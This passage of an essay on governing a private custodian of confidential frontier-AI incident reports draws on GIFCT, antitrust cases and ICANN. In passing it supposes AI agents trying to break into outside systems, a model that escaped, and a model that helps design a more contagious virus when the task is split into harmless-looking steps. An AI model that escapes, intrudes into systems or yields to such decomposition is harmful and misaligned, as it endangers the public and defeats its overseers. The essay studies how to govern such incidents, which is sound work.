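A successful custodian would know every frontier developer's weaknesses, and its director could exploit that knowledge without leaking anything. Suppose she wants a reluctant developer to accept a stricter testing rule, and she mentions over lunch that she has been rereading the file on its model's escape last spring. Nobody could prove she made a threat, and she may believe the rule will save lives.

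The custodian would also define what counts as an incident. Suppose Developer X's agents try to enter outside systems 200 times in a quarter, and its safeguards block all but one. Developer Y's agents try five times and succeed four times. X looks 40 times worse if the custodian counts attempts, but Y looks four times worse if the custodian counts only successful entries. Both definitions are defensible, so an analyst who already distrusted X could choose to count attempts in good faith.

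A custodian that controls membership could punish a developer for criticizing it, or keep out a newcomer whose approach to safety its staff disliked. It could also harm a developer more subtly through the timing of warnings, since a warning sent the day before a product launch does more damage than one sent a week later. Staff who had overlooked the first of two matching reports would also have a reason to delay an alert that exposed their mistake.

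### A shared database of terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit with technology companies as members, has faced questions about several of these powers. Its database began in 2016 as a joint project of Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, writes that companies hesitated at first and that one technology officer predicted governments "would all come knocking" once they heard of the database. The companies went ahead after European lawmakers threatened legislation.

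When a GIFCT member finds a terrorist video, its software converts the video into a hash, a number that works like a fingerprint. The member adds the hash to the database with a label. If someone uploads the same video to another member's service, that member's software can spot the match and flag the video for a reviewer. That member then decides under its own rules whether to remove it. The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, representing about 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

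Only GIFCT and members that have signed its information-sharing agreement can use the database. Douek calls such arrangements "content cartels", in which platforms jointly remove content or people without adequate oversight. When she wrote, outsiders could not see what the database contained or who had added an item, and no independent body could audit it or hear a challenge. One company's mistake could therefore spread to many services. Members could check each match themselves, but small ones rarely had the staff to do so.

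Douek also gives a good example of the benefits. One man in Poland ran JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that ISIS supporters had adopted, and struggled to moderate material in Arabic. He might have had to block Arabic altogether, but joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic way to find propaganda.

#### Reforms and their limits

GIFCT commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its effects on human rights. In *Human Rights Assessment*, Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) found that companies held all the decision-making power and that a board of four founding companies was not sustainable. GIFCT has since published updated criteria for adding hashes to its database, and its annual reports now give far more detail than the first, which ran to about 1,500 words in 2019. Members can comment on one another's entries. According to GIFCT (2025), researchers from START, an academic consortium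 that studies terrorism, led a review of the database in 2024. Members elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026. BSR later wrote that GIFCT's openness had helped win stakeholders' trust, though BSR has also worked with GIFCT on training GIFCT's members.

These reforms let outsiders see much more but give them little power to correct a mistake. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still hold three of the five board seats. By the end of 2025, members had commented on only about 2% of hashes, so no second company had recorded a view on the rest. The company that added a hash decides whether to remove it, and GIFCT describes no central appeal for the person whose content it matches.

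One reform also widened the database's reach. At first it covered only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIS. GIFCT later added attackers' livestreams, then manifestos and other propaganda, and now classifies much of the content by behavior. In *HRIA Response Letter*, Rasmussen (2021) presented the review behind this change partly as a way to address bias in counterterrorism, which had focused disproportionately on Islamist groups. That was a fair reason, but about three quarters of the behavior labels are now for "glorification" of terrorist acts, a category that Douek considers notoriously vague. An AI custodian would face the same choice between a short list of reportable events, which would miss new dangers, and a category such as "worrying behavior", which could cover almost anything.

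Misuse of a secret list is also hard to prove. Adult performers sued Meta, alleging that it had put them on its list of dangerous people and organizations because they used competitors of the website OnlyFans. *Meta Beats Lawsuit Claiming it Blacklisted OnlyFans Competitors* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that the judge ruled for Meta because the performers had not proved their claim. He did so despite Meta's "questionable recordkeeping", according to *Judge Says ‘No Choice’ But To Grant Judgment To Meta* (Mealey's, 2024). The performers may have been wrong, but good records would have made that easier to establish. A custodian should log who made each decision and why.

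### Exclusion without a hearing

Antitrust law gives a company one way to challenge its exclusion. In 1958 Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member of the New York Stock Exchange, arranged private telephone lines to ten member firms so he could get prices quickly. The exchange approved the lines temporarily. In February 1959, without warning Silver, it ordered its members to disconnect them. Silver telephoned, wrote and traveled to New York to ask why, but officials told him the exchange did not disclose its reasons. One of his two firms soon stopped operating.

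In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held the exchange liable for having its members cut off Silver's firm. Such a joint cutoff by competitors would ordinarily violate antitrust law. The exchange argued that securities law required it to regulate its members' dealings. The Court agreed that this duty could justify some restrictions, but not one imposed without telling Silver the charges and letting him answer them. It did not need to decide whether the exchange's reasons were good.

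The exchange had objected that a hearing could expose its informants to defamation suits. Justice Goldberg replied that the exchange could limit attendance to the parties and necessary witnesses. He also thought it could act quickly enough to protect investors. Justice Stewart dissented, partly because some cases might require action before a hearing. A custodian could satisfy both justices by immediately suspending a member that leaked a report and holding a closed hearing within a week.

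The Court narrowed this protection in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). An expulsion is no longer illegal merely because the firm had no hearing. Unless the group has market power or controls something that firms need in order to compete, the expelled firm has to prove that its expulsion harmed competition. A developer that lost only the Frontier Model Forum's reports might struggle to prove this, but one that lost its hospital and bank customers would have a much stronger case. Antitrust law would not help a server owner whom the custodian had failed to warn.

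### The comparison with ICANN

Gabriel Accascina, the former UN official who criticized SAFE, the industry's draft exchange, compares it with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. ICANN grew out of a 1998 US government paper that he contributed to. He argues in CircleID that private leadership brought speed and technical skill, but that ICANN's designers wrongly assumed they could easily add international accountability later. That took until 2016, when the United States gave up its special role. He expects SAFE's categories and working habits to become fixed during its pilot, so he wants it to include participants from more countries and public institutions from the start.

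ICANN is a useful but imperfect comparison for SAFE. Until 2016, ICANN performed its central task under a contract with the US Commerce Department, so it answered to one government, though others had little say. SAFE's draft admits governments only as observers without control, so SAFE would start with less outside supervision than ICANN did. But companies that disliked SAFE could set up a rival, whereas the internet needs a single master directory of names.

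#### Confidential reports and public lessons

Accascina's rule for SAFE is "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions should be narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks, but it should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

This rule suits most near misses. Company A's report on its escaped agent would stay secret, but every developer, including those outside the exchange, could learn which connection to check. Outsiders could also see what the custodian regarded as a lesson and criticize its choices.

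The rule works badly for dangerous capabilities, because the lesson itself may be dangerous. Suppose a developer finds that its model will help design a more contagious virus if the user divides the task into four harmless-looking steps. Other developers need to know the steps to block them, but an attacker could use the same information. A time limit doesn't help much either, because a recipe for a virus may still work in ten years.

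The custodian could instead give the four steps only to developers, and publish its general conclusion and the defenses outsiders can use, such as closer screening of synthetic DNA orders. Attackers could learn even from the general conclusion that a method exists, so the custodian should sometimes withhold it until the main developers have updated their safeguards. When the time limit expired, outside biosecurity experts would decide whether to extend the secrecy for another year.

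The custodian should also publish how many lessons it is withholding. If the number rose from 3 to 40 in a year, outsiders would have reason to ask whether the custodian had started hiding embarrassing material as well as dangerous material.

### Remedies and their costs

Each way of making a custodian more accountable costs some secrecy or speed.

| Remedy | Abuse it could reveal or limit | Cost |
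|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Buried reports and late warnings | More people read the secrets |
| Appeal | Unfair exclusion or accusation | Days or weeks of delay, unless the decision takes effect first |
| Delayed publication of decisions | Favoritism in the timing of warnings | Clues to who reported what |
| Term limits | A director who uses files as leverage | Slower decisions by inexperienced leaders; more former leaders who know secrets |
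| Splitting custody | Misuse by any one body | Slower detection of patterns; more places to hack |
| Sunset clause | A mandate that outlives its purpose | Less sharing as the end approaches |

An appeal helps only people who know that the custodian has made a decision about them. A developer knows when it has lost its membership, but the owner of the server in Company A's near miss would not know that staff had decided not to send a warning. An audit is the most important remedy because only someone who reads the files can discover that kind of failure.

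The audit need not cover every report. Suppose the custodian receives 120 reports a year and mishandles six. An auditor who reads 40 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. But another team would then learn a third of the year's secrets, so its members would need the same security rules as the custodian's staff. BSR has suggested exploring outside audits and access for trusted researchers at Lantern, a program technology companies use to share signals of child sexual exploitation.

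Delayed publication would let many more people check the custodian's work. A year after each decision, the custodian could publish when the report arrived, when it sent a warning and why it waited. With only six developers, even a list of dates could identify the source, so the custodian might have to group several cases. If a report concerns a dangerous capability, the custodian should publish the dates without describing the finding.

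A single five-year term would prevent a director from spending decades building influence over developers. Analysts should be able to stay longer, because they need time to learn how the systems work. Keeping them would also leave fewer former employees who know what is in old files.

Splitting custody by function would be better than splitting it by developer. If two bodies each served three of the six developers, there would be a 60% chance that two developers with matching reports belonged to different bodies, in which case neither body would see the match. Instead, one archive could hold all the reports and send warnings, while a second body decided on membership and a third handled appeals. The archive's staff would then know every developer's weaknesses but could not expel anyone. Routine decisions would take longer, but urgent warnings would not have to wait for the other bodies. Cryptography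 could also limit how much the archive's staff can read.

A sunset clause would end the custodian's mandate after perhaps five years unless its founders or a legislature renewed it. Just Security's *GIFCT Possibly the Most Important Acronym You've Never Heard Of* notes that GIFCT's database may have begun as a temporary solution, and temporary arrangements easily become permanent. But members share partly because they would lose future reports if they refused, and this incentive weakens as a known end date approaches. If renewal were decided two years in advance, only custodians that were going to close would have this problem. The clause should also specify who would destroy or inherit the archive.

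### Compared with a government

Even a badly supervised private custodian may be less dangerous than a government with the same files, because it has no police, army or spies to act on them. A government that learned how a model breaks into power networks could use the method against another country, or use a developer's file to prosecute a company that had criticized it. Companies can also leave a private body. X, which helped found GIFCT as Twitter, left in 2025. The freedom to leave limits a custodian's power, although each departure also takes away information.

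The reply is that people can do more about a government that misbehaves than about a private body that does. Voters can replace a government, and courts can enforce constitutional limits on its searches and require fair procedures. Those constraints mostly don't bind private bodies. Governments also investigate themselves. For example, the public knows how few participants contributed to CISA's automated service in its early years because an inspector general examined it. Nobody has published comparable figures for the Frontier Model Forum.

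These advantages shrink when the data is secret. Voters can't judge how officials use a file they have never heard of, and judges often defer to the government on national security. Public control is therefore weakest over information about dangerous capabilities, which is also the information a state could do the most harm with. Public control would work better for decisions about membership and definitions, which need much less secrecy.

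A private body that quietly does what officials want could have the disadvantages of both private and government bodies. While Elon Musk was running X and working for the US government, Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* asked how GIFCT would respond to pressure to focus its resources on drug cartels and other criminal groups. A government could use such pressure to get content removed when it has no legal power to order the removal, and the people affected might not know whom to sue.

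A private custodian could reasonably keep the files and warnings while a public agency had the power to review expulsions. Securities law moved toward this arrangement after Silver's case. In 1963 the Securities and Exchange Commission could order an exchange to change certain rules but could not review how the exchange applied them to a particular firm. Congress gave the Commission that power in 1975. An agency reviewing a developer's expulsion would need the hearing record and the evidence behind it, but not the rest of the archive.
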